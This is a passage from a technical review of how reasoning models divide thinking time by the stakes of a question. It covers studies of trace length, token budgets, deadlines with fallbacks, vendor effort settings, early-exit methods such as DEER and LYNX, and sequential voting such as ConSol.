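For *C* = 10, 100 and 1,000, this gives about 1,400, 3,900 and 6,200 tokens. If *C* is 4 or less, the model should guess immediately. As in the diffusion model, each tenfold increase in stakes adds a roughly constant amount of thinking, but here the model uses it to search longer before giving up. Whatever the stakes, it should stop as soon as it finds the step.

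This assumes that the model can recognise the right step when it finds it. The confident wrong guesses in Scalena and colleagues' traces show that it sometimes can't. So high stakes are also a reason to check an answer after finding it, preferably by a method that doesn't rely on the same steps.

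## How reasoning models divide their thinking time

Stakes can affect how long a model thinks only if the model, or the system around it, can give some questions more thought than others. Reasoning models already write longer traces for harder problems, but researchers have only recently begun to test whether the models spend the extra tokens where they help most.

### People and models on the same problems

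De Varda and colleagues (2025) found across seven tasks that reasoning models tend to produce their longest traces on the problems that take people longest. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed these data to see whether people and models keep working once a problem turns out to be hard. Wang separates difficulty registration, or sensitivity to how hard a problem is, from deliberation allocation, or how a solver distributes further work after running into difficulty.

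The analysis covers three tasks. H-ARC consists of 400 visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and builds a new grid that follows it. INTUIT has 144 short stories that require physical or social intuition, and Cortes has 86 problems about relations, each with two possible answers. The six reasoning models, all from 2025, were made by DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and OpenAI.

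On the visual puzzles, the rank correlation between trace length and the time people took was weak, between 0.16 and 0.30 for the five models with enough data. For DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning trace, the correlation between output length and human time was −0.05.

To study allocation, Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. Without this control, hard puzzles would distort the comparison, because they take longer and also produce more failures. The regression was, in outline,

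log(duration) = puzzle + solver + *β* × correct + *γ* × correct × model.

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "model" is 1 for a reasoning model and 0 for a person. The coefficient *β* measures how much longer people's successful attempts are than their failed ones, and *γ* measures how much this difference in models differs from that in people.

People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, while the models' failed attempts lasted about 26% longer than their successful ones. Those figures come from separate fits. In the joint regression, *γ* was −0.66 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50), so the ratio of successful to failed duration was about half as large for models as for people.

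Some of the people who failed seem to have given up early. The fastest quarter of failed human attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Controlling for the number of changes roughly halved the extra time people spent on successful attempts. The models' failed traces contained more expressions of hesitation, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length.

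The models' longest traces were not necessarily wasted, because a model with the best available stopping rule could also spend longer on its wrong answers than on its right ones. In the calculation at the end of the previous section, a model that faces a penalty of 100 for an error looks for a decisive step and gives up after about 3,900 tokens. All its wrong answers come at that point, whereas about two-thirds of its right answers come earlier, after about 900 tokens on average.

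Wang similarly points out that a solver has to judge whether further work is worthwhile before knowing the outcome. Models might persist because they overestimate how much continuing will help, or because their training rewarded features of long responses. To find out whether the extra length helps, Wang proposes giving randomly chosen token budgets to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, longer runs solve more problems, even though some of them still fail.

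The INTUIT results were in the same direction as those for the visual puzzles (*γ* = −0.41), but the relational problems were an exception. When Wang fitted the reasoning models' data separately, their successful traces were longer than their failed ones, and people showed the same pattern. A joint fit on the 58 problems both groups attempted reversed the models' result, because it estimated each problem's difficulty mainly from the much larger human sample. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, so neither result deserves much weight.

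The evidence from the visual puzzles is firmer, but each model attempted each puzzle only once, so it doesn't show how any single model behaves when it retries a puzzle. The models' 26% figure depends on comparisons between different models. The four models with the most data also solved only 5% to 20% of the puzzles for which they gave a usable answer, so they had little opportunity to learn which of their attempts were promising.

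### Several questions, one budget

In these tasks, every answer was worth the same. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) varied the value of answers by giving models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. The model saw all the questions and their point values at the start and had one token budget for the whole exam. It could answer in any order, skip questions and return to them later. In the main test of value, each question was worth a random number of points from 1 to 15.

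The best way to use such a budget is to put tokens where they would add the most expected points. Suppose another thousand tokens would raise the chance of solving a 15-point question from 10% to 12%, or the chance of solving a 5-point question from 50% to 70%. They would add 0.3 expected points on the first question and 1 on the second, so the 5-point question should get them. A more valuable question therefore shouldn't always get more tokens, but because Fan and colleagues assigned the points at random, a good allocation would still give more to valuable questions on average.

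The seven models hardly gave more tokens to questions that were worth more. The correlation between a question's value and the tokens used on it averaged 0.00 in the 5-question exams, 0.04 with 10 questions, and 0.11 with 20. A question's position mattered much more. After allowing for difficulty, the correlation between how late a question came and the tokens used on it was −0.17, −0.38 and −0.48, respectively. The models mostly worked through the exam in order and ran short of tokens before the end. The five smaller models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the short exams but only 40% in the long ones. Two DeepSeek-V4 models reached fewer than 30% of the questions in the long exams.

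The order of the questions could therefore lower a model's score. The DeepSeek-V4 models tended to start at the top even when the hardest questions came first and were worth the least, and they scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first. In one set of 10-question exams, the seven models spent about a third of their tokens on questions they still got wrong when allowed up to 40,960 tokens per question.

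Telling the models to plan their budget spread the tokens more evenly but did not direct them to the valuable questions. In the 20-question exams, it raised the share of questions that the five smaller models worked on from 40% to 54%, while the correlation with value fell from 0.16 to 0.08. The simpler method of dividing the budget equally and running each of the 20 questions separately worked better. Every model scored higher this way than in the shared exam, by 5 points on average. In the 5-question exams, however, sharing the budget was slightly better.

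A wrong answer in these exams scored the same as a blank, so the experiment tests only whether models respond to possible gains, not possible losses. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that a capable model will divide its thinking sensibly once it is given the value of each answer.

### Choosing between a fast and a slow answer

A developer can instead let a separate component decide which questions get more thought. In the system in *When to Think Deeply*, a small mathematics model first gives a bare answer, using about five tokens. A second network, the controller, reads the question and the answer, along with signs of reliability such as the probabilities of the answer's tokens. It estimates how much a slower reasoning model would improve the result, Δ*Q*, and how much the slow model would cost, *K*, then calculates

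*S* = Δ*Q* − *λK*,

where *λ* sets the weight on cost. The slow model takes over if *S* reaches a threshold.

The researchers trained the controller on questions that both models had answered. They then chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on 2,000 other questions without exceeding a limit on the number of slow calls.

On 5,000 test questions, the controller sent 410 (8.2%) to slow reasoning. Accuracy rose from 47.90% to 48.92%, a net gain of 51 right answers. The slow model corrected 111 of the fast answers, so it must have replaced about 60 right answers with wrong ones. When the researchers sent 410 randomly chosen questions to the slow model, accuracy fell to 46.76%. When they instead sent the questions whose fast answers had the lowest average token log-probability, a simple measure of confidence, accuracy was 48.22%.

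Slow reasoning therefore made results worse on a typical question in this set-up, and the system improved only because the controller chose well when to use it. A stronger slow model might have helped on far more questions.

In the formula, stakes multiply Δ*Q*. Average token use rose from 5 to 519, and the system's score fell from 0.4789 to 0.4731 on the researchers' overall measure, which penalizes token use and badly formatted answers. By these figures, the slow calls would have left the score unchanged if a right answer had been worth about 1.6 times as much and the penalties had stayed the same. But where Δ*Q* is negative, higher stakes lower *S* further.

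### Deadlines and fallbacks

So far, each extra token or second has carried a steady penalty. With a deadline, a slightly longer trace may do no harm or may make the whole answer useless. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) studies this problem in a simulated automated laboratory, where a model reads measurements of a sample and decides what to do with it. The next step is due at a fixed time, whether or not the model has finished, so the software needs a fallback, which is an action it can take without the model. Here the fallback is to reject the sample, and after that an answer in favour of accepting it comes too late to matter.

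Without a deadline, thinking helped Claude Haiku 5.5 a great deal but had no detectable benefit for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The researchers measured decision regret, the expected loss compared with the best possible action, on a scale where accepting a good sample earns 1 point and accepting a bad one loses 1. Over 1,200 decisions, thinking at low effort cut Haiku's regret from 0.268 to 0.057. Much of the improvement came from recognising that no time remained for further work on the sample. Medium and high effort brought no detectable further gain. Sonnet's regret was already 0.062 without thinking.

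To isolate the effect of a deadline, the researchers recorded Haiku's answers to 1,200 new decisions and when each answer arrived, then calculated what would have happened under different deadlines. With thinking switched on, 45% of answers arrived within 2.1 seconds. These were worth an average of 0.051 points more than rejecting the sample, while the late answers would have been worth 0.251 points more than rejecting it. Of the answers that arrived in time, 96% had used no thinking tokens.

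Measuring speed and quality separately would hide this problem. An engineer who multiplied the share of on-time answers (0.4525) by the average value of all answers (0.1605) would expect about 0.073 points per decision. The system would deliver only about 0.023, because the average value of the on-time answers is 0.0509.

The late answers may have been worth more because they concerned harder decisions, where a quick answer was more likely to be wrong. The study also doesn't show whether thinking is worth switching on with a deadline this short. Answers without thinking delivered 0.025 points more per decision in the main test, but in a repeat with 300 decisions, answers with thinking delivered more by a similar amount, a difference within the margin of error.

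What a deadline does to the case for a higher threshold depends on the fallback. Suppose that a quick answer is right 90% of the time and has a 95% chance of arriving before the deadline. A slower answer is right 97% of the time but has only a 50% chance of arriving. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs *C*. Assuming that late answers are no better or worse than on-time ones, the expected scores are:

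| Situation | Quick answer | Slower answer |
|---|---|---|
| *C* = 4, fallback scores 0 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| *C* = 8, fallback scores 0 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| *C* = 8, fallback costs 8 | −0.31 | −3.64 |

If missing a deadline triggers a harmless fallback, it works like abstaining. Doubling the penalty for an error then makes the slower answer the better choice, even though it misses half its deadlines. If the fallback is as bad as an error, the slower answer becomes a very bad choice. For example, when a system has to close a valve during a gas leak, doing nothing is the harmful mistake, so high stakes are a reason to answer sooner.

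A system can reduce the conflict by requesting a quick answer and a slower, reasoned one at the same time, then using the quick one if the slower one is late. When Barazandeh and colleagues applied this rule to recorded answers, it scored 0.0077 points more per decision, averaged over five deadlines, than whichever single mode was better at each deadline. It cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. A later live test was inconclusive.

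Other users' requests can also make an answer late. The researchers ran the open model Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The share of thinking-mode answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. If many high-stakes questions arrive together and each gets a longer reasoning trace, they may delay one another past their deadlines.

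### Effort settings in deployed models

*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models receive an effort level along with the prompt, and that Anthropic trained them to behave differently at each level. The level determines how "thorough and certain" Claude needs to be before it treats a task as finished, which is close to a stopping threshold. At higher effort, Claude reads more files, runs more tests and checks more of its work. At lower effort, it is more likely to ask the user for missing context. Higher effort needn't produce a longer trace, since Claude can drop the remaining checks if the first one finds the bug.

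Anthropic sets the default effort to medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 and to high for its other models. For Claude Fable 5.2, it advises developers that high effort already provides most of the gain in capability and that the maximum setting often adds little. So the maximum setting may not do much to prevent a mistake, even when the mistake would be very serious.

Within a given level, the companies say that models think longer mainly when a request is more complex. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes models that adjust their reasoning to the complexity of the request by default, and OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and think harder about complex ones. Developers can also influence how much a model thinks through the prompt. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message that needs more thought, but warns that the effect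 can depend on the exact wording. It also notes that its models tend to think less per request as a conversation grows longer, which could be a problem if the riskiest question comes last.

None of these guides lists the potential harm of a wrong answer as a reason to think longer. Besides complexity, they mention speed, cost and whether more effort improves quality in the developer's own tests. OpenAI comes closest to mentioning stakes, recommending high effort for "high-value tasks" and listing security review as a use for extra-high effort. But a parent's question about a child's medicine may have little commercial value even if a wrong answer could be dangerous. The models may still respond to such stakes even though the documentation doesn't mention it.

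The hard cap on total tokens acts like a deadline. According to Google, the cap doesn't change how the model allocates its thinking. A trace that reaches the cap stops, and the developer may pay for the thinking but receive an empty reply. OpenAI warns of the same outcome and suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first. A developer who raises the effort on risky questions but keeps a tight cap may therefore get fewer answers to those questions.

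Hallie recommends choosing effort as a general preference for a kind of work, not task by task. That suits a company that receives questions with similar stakes, but a general chatbot might get a request for a limerick and a question about an overdose in the same conversation. Several Claude models let developers change the effort level for a single message, so a company could raise it for the overdose question alone. But some part of its system would have to recognise the danger before the model did any extra thinking.

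## Stopping when the model looks confident

A developer has to set an effort level before the model starts thinking, whereas early-exit software can stop the model based on its reasoning so far. At each checkpoint in the trace, the software compares some signal of the model's readiness to answer with the stopping threshold, then either ends the thinking or lets it continue to the next checkpoint. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes several such methods, which differ mainly in the signal they use. The threshold is a single number, so a developer could easily raise it for a dangerous question.

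### How DEER works

*Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced DEER, one of the best-known methods. Reasoning models often write "Wait" when they finish one line of thought and begin another, and DEER uses each "Wait" as a checkpoint.

Suppose a model has just worked out that 17 × 24 is 408, and then generates "Wait". DEER replaces the word with a prompt for the final answer. The model gives a trial answer, and DEER measures the model's confidence by averaging the probability of the most likely token at each position. If the answer "408" takes three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the average is 0.98. That is above a threshold of 0.95, so DEER ends the thinking and the model writes out its answer. If the probabilities are 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, the average is 0.83, so DEER discards the trial answer, restores the "Wait" and lets the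 model continue thinking.

This average differs from both the probability that the answer is right and the probability that the model would give that answer, which in the second case is 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.60, or about 0.53. The difference is greatest for long answers. Suppose a 600-token program has three crucial tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and the rest are routine tokens with a probability of 1. The average is 0.9975, which would pass almost any threshold. Yang and colleagues noticed this problem on programming tasks, where stock phrases push the average up.

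In its first tests, on four models and four mathematics and science benchmarks, DEER shortened traces by 31% to 43% on average and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points. A later version of the paper, Yang et al. (2026), covers 11 models and 10 benchmarks and reports that DEER shortened traces by 19% to 80% and again raised accuracy slightly.

The results depended on both the threshold and the checkpoint. On one set of mathematics problems, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 saved few extra tokens and reduced accuracy a lot. Raising it to 1.0 made traces longer and also reduced accuracy. When DEER used "Alternatively" instead of "Wait" as its checkpoint, one model's average accuracy was 72.6% instead of 69.3%, but its traces were 31% shorter instead of 43%. "Alternatively" comes up less often, so the model had usually completed more of its reasoning by each checkpoint.

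### Other signals and their costs

Answer convergence treats a stable answer as evidence that the model can stop reasoning. The software prompts the model for an answer at regular intervals and stops the trace when several answers in a row match.

Other methods use signals from inside the model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, divided reasoning traces into chunks, each containing an intermediate answer, and had another language model label each answer right or wrong. They then trained a probe, a small network that estimates from the reasoning model's internal state whether the latest answer is right. On problems like those it was trained on, the average gap between the probe's confidence and its accuracy was usually less than 10 percentage points. Stopping when the probe was confident enough cut token use by up to 24% without reducing accuracy.

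*Entropy After ‹/Think›* (2025) uses a simpler measurement, which is how uncertain the model would be about the next token if its thinking ended now. Stopping based on this measurement saved 12% to 22% of tokens on two mathematics benchmarks. It also worked for Claude 3.7, whose token probabilities the researchers couldn't see, when they used a small local model to measure the uncertainty. In *When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the model rates from 0 to 100 whether its reasoning so far is sufficient, and stops only at 100.

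| Signal | What counts as evidence | What each check costs |
|---|---|---|
| Trial-answer confidence (DEER) | High token probabilities | A short answer |
| Answer convergence | Several answers in a row agree | A short answer, repeated until enough agree |
| Hidden-state probe | An internal state like those that went with right answers in training | Almost nothing, after training on labelled examples |
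| Uncertainty after the end marker | One next token is much likelier than the rest | About one token |
| Self-rating | The model gives its reasoning a high score | A score, plus rereading the question and trace |

Rereading can take far more processing than generating the answers. Software can avoid most of it by keeping the model's earlier computation in memory, but a developer who calls a model over the internet may not be able to do this. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, calculated that checking for convergence at fixed intervals without this memory would require rereading 11 to 53 times as many tokens as the full trace contains. They cite a rule tested by Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, that used 32% fewer tokens with the memory but 121% more without it.

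Saving tokens doesn't always save time. On one set of competition problems, Xiang and colleagues found that DEER cut average output from 6,562 to 4,514 tokens but raised the time per question from 8.3 to 15.6 seconds. The implementation they tested made every question in a batch wait until all were ready for checking. Yang and colleagues had measured a time saving of more than 40% using different software.

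### An audit of early stopping

Each of these methods did well in its inventors' tests. In their audit, Nguyen and colleagues compared ten methods on the same traces, so no method could do better by luckily getting better traces. Each of five models first answered every question with full reasoning, and the researchers stored the traces. They then replayed each trace, giving every method only the text up to the current checkpoint. When a method signaled a stop, the model generated an answer from that point. The researchers also counted the tokens each method used for its checks.

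The eight benchmarks covered mathematics and science, programming, and factuality, which here means avoiding common misconceptions and made-up claims. For comparison, the researchers included an oracle that knows the right answers. From a fixed set of token budgets, it picks the smallest one that gives a right answer to each question. These are some of the accuracies for GPT-OSS-20B:

| Method | Mathematics and science | Programming | Factuality |
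|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.381 | 0.385 | 0.536 |
| CoDE-Stop | 0.601 | 0.424 | 0.593 |
| DEER | 0.773 | 0.528 | 0.594 |
| Full reasoning | 0.824 | 0.510 | 0.611 |
| Oracle | 0.894 | 0.624 | 0.703 |

CoDE-Stop, which tracks how confidence changes during the trace, stopped far too early on mathematics and science. Stopping too early was the most common failure for most of the methods.

Nguyen and colleagues scored methods on both accuracy and token use by multiplying two fractions. The first is the share of the accuracy gap between no reasoning and the oracle that a method closes. The second is the oracle's token use divided by the method's. A method that closed three-quarters of the gap with twice the oracle's tokens would score 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.38. With GPT-OSS-20B, DEER scored 0.381 on mathematics and science but only 0.074 on programming and 0.095 on factuality. Its programming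 answers were as accurate as those from full reasoning, so the low programming score mostly reflects token use, which by these figures was about eight times the oracle's.

On factuality, stopping early could be worse than not reasoning at all. Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.569 with full reasoning, 0.524 with none, and 0.465 when DEER stopped its reasoning early.

The oracle is a generous standard because it counts a question as correct if the model answers it correctly at any budget. If a model guessed independently on a yes-or-no question at five different budgets, at least one guess would be right 97% of the time. Some of the oracle's lead on factuality, where one benchmark has only two possible answers, is probably luck of this kind, which no real stopping rule could capture.

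### Right answers that get worse or lack support

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether further reasoning can make a model's answers less accurate. If it never did, a developer could protect an important answer simply by stopping the model later. They chose exit points at random so that no stopping method's choice of points could bias the result. At each point they generated eight answers and counted how many were right. For every pair of points, they then measured how far accuracy fell from the earlier to the later, counting a rise as zero, and averaged the results.

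For example, suppose 6, 8 and 5 of the eight answers are right at three successive points. Accuracy falls by 12.5 percentage points from the first point to the last and by 37.5 from the second to the last. It rises from the first to the second, which counts as a fall of zero, so the average fall over the three pairs is about 17 points. With only eight answers at each point, chance would produce some falls, so the researchers also simulated traces in which true accuracy never declined and subtracted their average fall from the measured one.

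The remaining effect averaged 1.2 percentage points, and was 3.6 points for GPT-OSS-20B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Reasoning sometimes undoes right answers, but the effect was small in this test, and average accuracy still rose with more reasoning.

A separate language model also rated, from 10 to 100, how well the reasoning supported right answers. For GPT-OSS-20B's right answers to graduate-level science questions, full reasoning averaged 85.2, and reasoning cut short by DEER averaged 18.9 points lower. Some of this drop is expected because a shorter trace has less room for justification, and the rating doesn't show whether the text reflects the reasoning model's actual computation. But a doctor checking a recommendation needs an explanation as well as a correct answer. If early exit removes that explanation, it may make mistakes harder to catch, even when it doesn't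 cause them.

### Why agreement can mislead

Mo and colleagues tested answer convergence much more thoroughly. They tried 3,520 rules by replaying stored traces from two models on three sets of competition mathematics problems. The rules differed in how often they asked for an answer, how many successive answers they compared, how many of these had to agree, and how soon they could stop. The researchers set three standards for success in advance. The strictest required a rule to lose no more than 1 percentage point of accuracy and save at least 10% of tokens, and the loosest allowed a loss of 3.5 points for a saving of at least 30%.

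None of the 3,520 rules met any of the standards. Among those that lost no more than 1 point, the largest saving was 0.2%.

For example, in one trace the model had to find the cosine of an angle, and the right answer was −24/25. When asked early on, it answered 0, and it gave that answer 27 times in a row, until almost halfway through the trace. It then moved on to the right answer. The 0 was probably just a placeholder, but even a rule that required 24 matching answers would have accepted it.

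The researchers also asked for the answer with two different wordings at the same points. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace, but only 16% of the time in the final third, so early answers depend heavily on the wording. Each new answer also draws on most of the same text as the last, so 24 matching answers are far from independent.

When stopping on agreement changed the final answer, it usually prevented a correction. One rule, which required 12 matching answers, stopped the model 216 times on an answer it would later have abandoned. In 155 of these cases, the model would have replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Stopping early preserved a right answer in only 16.

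DEER met all three standards on the same problems. Mo and colleagues tried it with a range of thresholds:

| DEER threshold | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −11.43 | 42.6% |
| 0.95 | −5.87 | 34.8% |
| 0.97 | −2.75 | 31.9% |
| 0.99 | −1.03 | 29.6% |
| 0.995 | −0.33 | 28.2% |
| 0.9999 | +0.06 | 20.8% |

DEER differs from the convergence rules in both its signal and its checkpoints. The researchers tested the two separately and found that both helped, but the signal mattered more. Among rules that lost no more than 1 point, checking for agreement at DEER's checkpoints saved at most 3.9% of tokens. Checking confidence at fixed intervals saved up to 13.9%, and DEER, which checks confidence at its own checkpoints, saved 28.3%.

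### Why the two studies disagree about DEER

DEER lost far fewer points in one study than in the other, and the threshold probably explains much of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues ran it at its default threshold, probably close to 0.95. With GPT-OSS-20B, it lost 5.1 points on mathematics and science. Mo and colleagues measured a similar loss of 5.87 points at 0.95, but a loss of only 0.33 points at 0.995. They chose the higher threshold using the same problems, so the 0.33 figure may be slightly too low.

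The studies also used different models. Mo and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they submitted DEER's trial answer as the final one, whereas in the audit the model wrote a new answer after each stop.

Even if the threshold explains the average, the same setting can affect models very differently. In the audit, DEER's loss on mathematics and science ranged from 1.7 points for Google's Gemma 4 E4B to 11.6 for Qwen3.5-4B. A company that tuned its threshold on one model and kept it after switching to another could get far more errors. A stricter threshold may transfer better between models. Mo and colleagues' setting of 0.995 also met their strictest standard on two models they hadn't used to choose it.

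Trained stopping rules can fail in the same way. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary competition mathematics. For one model, its average calibration error was 3 percentage points on that kind of problem but 28 on the harder AIME problems. In the audit, a trained method called TERMINATOR reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on mathematics and science from 0.824 to 0.450, even though it was trained on mathematics problems.

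There may be no single best rule to transfer. According to Mo and colleagues' summary, Dong and colleagues compared rules across 18 combinations of task and model. Learned rules did best on open-ended mathematics, while calibrated confidence scores did best on multiple-choice questions. On the hardest benchmarks, no rule saved much computation while staying within their limit on right answers lost by stopping early.

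### When wrong answers look confident

Raising a confidence threshold filters out wrong answers only if they tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Xiang and colleagues tested how far this holds for DEER. DEER's developers had already found that Qwen3 models were overconfident, and had added a second condition for stopping that required these models to generate the end-of-thinking marker by themselves after giving a trial answer.

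Xiang and colleagues tested the two conditions separately on 500 mathematics problems. The version that used only confidence was the least accurate, and the version that checked only whether the model ended its own thinking did better. Apparently, a model can assign high probability to every token of an answer and still be likely to continue reasoning, and that likelihood provides information that confidence in the answer does not.

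Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, found more evidence of this. They explored several continuations at once and kept the ones the model gave the highest average probability. On 100 mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 84% to 92% and shortened the average response from 3,419 to 2,609 tokens, not counting the discarded continuations. In the traces they kept, the end-of-thinking marker tended to be the model's top choice as soon as it became a candidate. In ordinary generation, the model often misses these shorter traces because it picks one token at a time.

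For a high-stakes question, a developer might therefore do better to require a second kind of evidence than to raise the confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.99. But the marker comes from the same model and trace as the confidence score, so both can be wrong together.

### A confidence dial

*LYNX* (Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to offering the control a developer would want for high-stakes questions. It uses a trained probe to estimate, at words such as "hmm" and "wait", whether stopping there would give a right answer. The developer chooses a confidence level, such as 90% or 95%, and the system converts it into a threshold for the probe.

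The conversion uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from examples with known outcomes. In the paper's worked examples, LYNX stops only if the probe's score would be unusually high for a point where stopping is a mistake. At the 95% level, about 5% of such points should still score high enough for LYNX to stop. Taken literally, the paper's equations would make LYNX stop sooner at higher levels, but in the paper's examples and results, it stops later.

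Akgül and colleagues say the confidence level guarantees that an early exit will be right with at least that probability. The procedure in their examples supports a weaker claim, that at the 95% level only about 5% of bad exit points will pass. Suppose stopping would be wrong at 900 possible exit points and right at 100. About 45 of the 900 would pass by accident. If 80 of the 100 good points also passed, 45 of the 125 exits, or 36%, would be mistakes. A long trace also gives LYNX many chances to stop wrongly. With 14 bad exit points and an independent 5% risk at each, the chance of at least one mistaken exit is 51%. Formal sequential tests are designed to handle this problem of repeated checks.

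The guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble those used to set the threshold. Akgül and colleagues set their thresholds on mathematics problems and then applied them to common-sense questions. They acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold after such a change, and recommend setting the thresholds again on suitable questions when reliability matters.

Their results show what raising the level achieves in practice. These are for QwQ-32B, the largest model they tested:

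| Level | Mathematics: accuracy | Tokens | Common sense: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 79.8% | 1,968 | 84.4% | 394 |
| 80% | 87.0% | 2,511 | 84.9% | 548 |
| 90% | 89.0% | 2,816 | 84.8% | 667 |
| 95% | 90.8% | 3,061 | 84.9% | 770 |
| 97% | 91.4% | 3,379 | 84.5% | 911 |
| Full reasoning | 91.0% | 3,945 | 84.6% | 1,021 |

Raising the confidence threshold from 70% to 95% made the model much more reliable on mathematics. On the common-sense questions, it nearly doubled the length of the output without improving reliability, so raising it would not help there however high the stakes. The model had apparently worked out all it was going to within a few hundred tokens.

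In Mo and colleagues' tests, raising DEER's threshold from 0.95 to 0.995 recovered 5.5 percentage points of accuracy but reduced the token saving by 6.6 percentage points. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 20, the added accuracy is worth about 1.2 points per question. It is still worth 0.055 points if a wrong answer loses nothing, so a developer who places little value on tokens would want the higher threshold even for ordinary questions.

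Raising the confidence level can reduce accuracy. A smaller DeepSeek model solved 76.2% of the mathematics problems when LYNX stopped it at the 95% level, 74.6% at 97%, and only 68.0% with full reasoning. When it reasoned for longer, the model sometimes abandoned a right answer or ran out of tokens before giving one. For that model, raising the level as far as possible on a high-stakes question would make an error more likely.

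Once the threshold is high enough to prevent most premature stops, raising it further mainly returns the system to full reasoning, including its errors. At the 97% level, QwQ-32B still got 8.6% of the mathematics problems wrong. If it had to answer every problem, it would lose points on average whenever the penalty for a wrong answer was more than about 10.6 times the reward for a right one.

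## Stopping by sequential statistical tests

A sequential test sets one error rate for all the checks software makes before stopping, however many there are. These tests work best when the evidence comes from separate attempts at a question, which are much like the coin tosses in Wald's test.

### Voting over repeated answers

A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, means asking the question several times and returning the most common answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school mathematics problems from 56.5% with one reasoning trace to 74.4% with 40. Voting can help even a model that is usually wrong. If 30% of its answers are right and the rest are scattered over many different values, the right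 answer will still be the most common.

Sampling forty traces takes about forty times as much compute as sampling one, and on an easy question the first few may already agree. *CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a version of Wald's sequential test to stop sampling once the leading answer is reliably ahead of the runner-up.

### Setting the limit by the stakes

As a simplified example of such a test, suppose a model's first attempt at a question gives the answer 12, and a developer wants to know whether 12 is the model's usual answer. She compares the hypothesis that the model gives this answer 70% of the time with the hypothesis that it does so 50% of the time. Each further attempt that gives 12 multiplies the likelihood ratio between them by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each attempt that gives any other answer multiplies it by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

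She also chooses two error rates. One, *α*, is the chance of accepting 12 when its true share is 50%. The other, *β*, is the chance of rejecting it when its true share is 70%. Wald's limits are then approximately

upper limit = (1 − *β*)/*α* and lower limit = *β*/(1 − *α*).

With *α* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.10, the limits are 18 and 0.105. She accepts the answer 12 after nine votes in a row for it, which bring the ratio to 20.7, and rejects it after five in a row against it, which bring the ratio to 0.08. If one vote goes against 12 along the way, she needs 11 votes for it instead of 9 to accept it.

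Suppose that accepting an answer the model gives only half the time loses 20 points. With *α* = 0.05, the expected loss in such cases is about 1 point. If the penalty rises to 200 points, she can keep the expected loss the same by cutting *α* to 0.005. The upper limit then rises to 180, and she needs 16 unanimous votes. If the true share is 70%, the average number of votes rises from about 30 to about 55. As in the diffusion model, each further tenfold increase in stakes adds roughly the same amount of work.

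This is a very clear example of stakes setting a threshold. How serious an error would be determines the error rate, which determines the limit. Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem shows that no test with the same error rates needs fewer votes on average. But the error rates apply only to the two shares she chose. If the model gives the answer 60% of the time, the votes barely favor either share on average, and she will accept the answer around four times in ten.

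### ConSol in practice

ConSol uses much less demanding settings. It compares the two most common answers and tests whether the leader's share of their combined votes is 50% or 50.01%. Lee, Qi and colleagues set *β* to about 0.95. They argued that most leading answers are far ahead, and that when no answer dominates, the leader is less likely to be right and further sampling is less valuable. With these settings, the upper limit is only about 1.0005 and each vote for the leader multiplies the ratio by 1.0002, so in effect ConSol stops when one answer leads by three votes.

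The stated *α* of 0.05 therefore means little. If two answers were equally common, one would almost certainly get three votes ahead eventually, and ConSol would return it. If one answer gets 60% of their combined votes, the other still has a 23% chance of getting three ahead first. At 90%, that chance is about 0.1%, so the rule works well on questions where the model nearly always gives the same answer.

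These are the results for ConSol's main version, which could make up to 256 attempts per question:

| Model and problems | Accuracy, vote over 40 | Accuracy, ConSol | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort, AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 63.9% |
| o3-mini, medium effort, AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| o3-mini, high effort, AIME 2024 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort, GPQA-Diamond | 68.2% | 66.7% | 86.2% |
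| GPT-4o mini, school mathematics | 94.2% | 93.5% | 88.6% |

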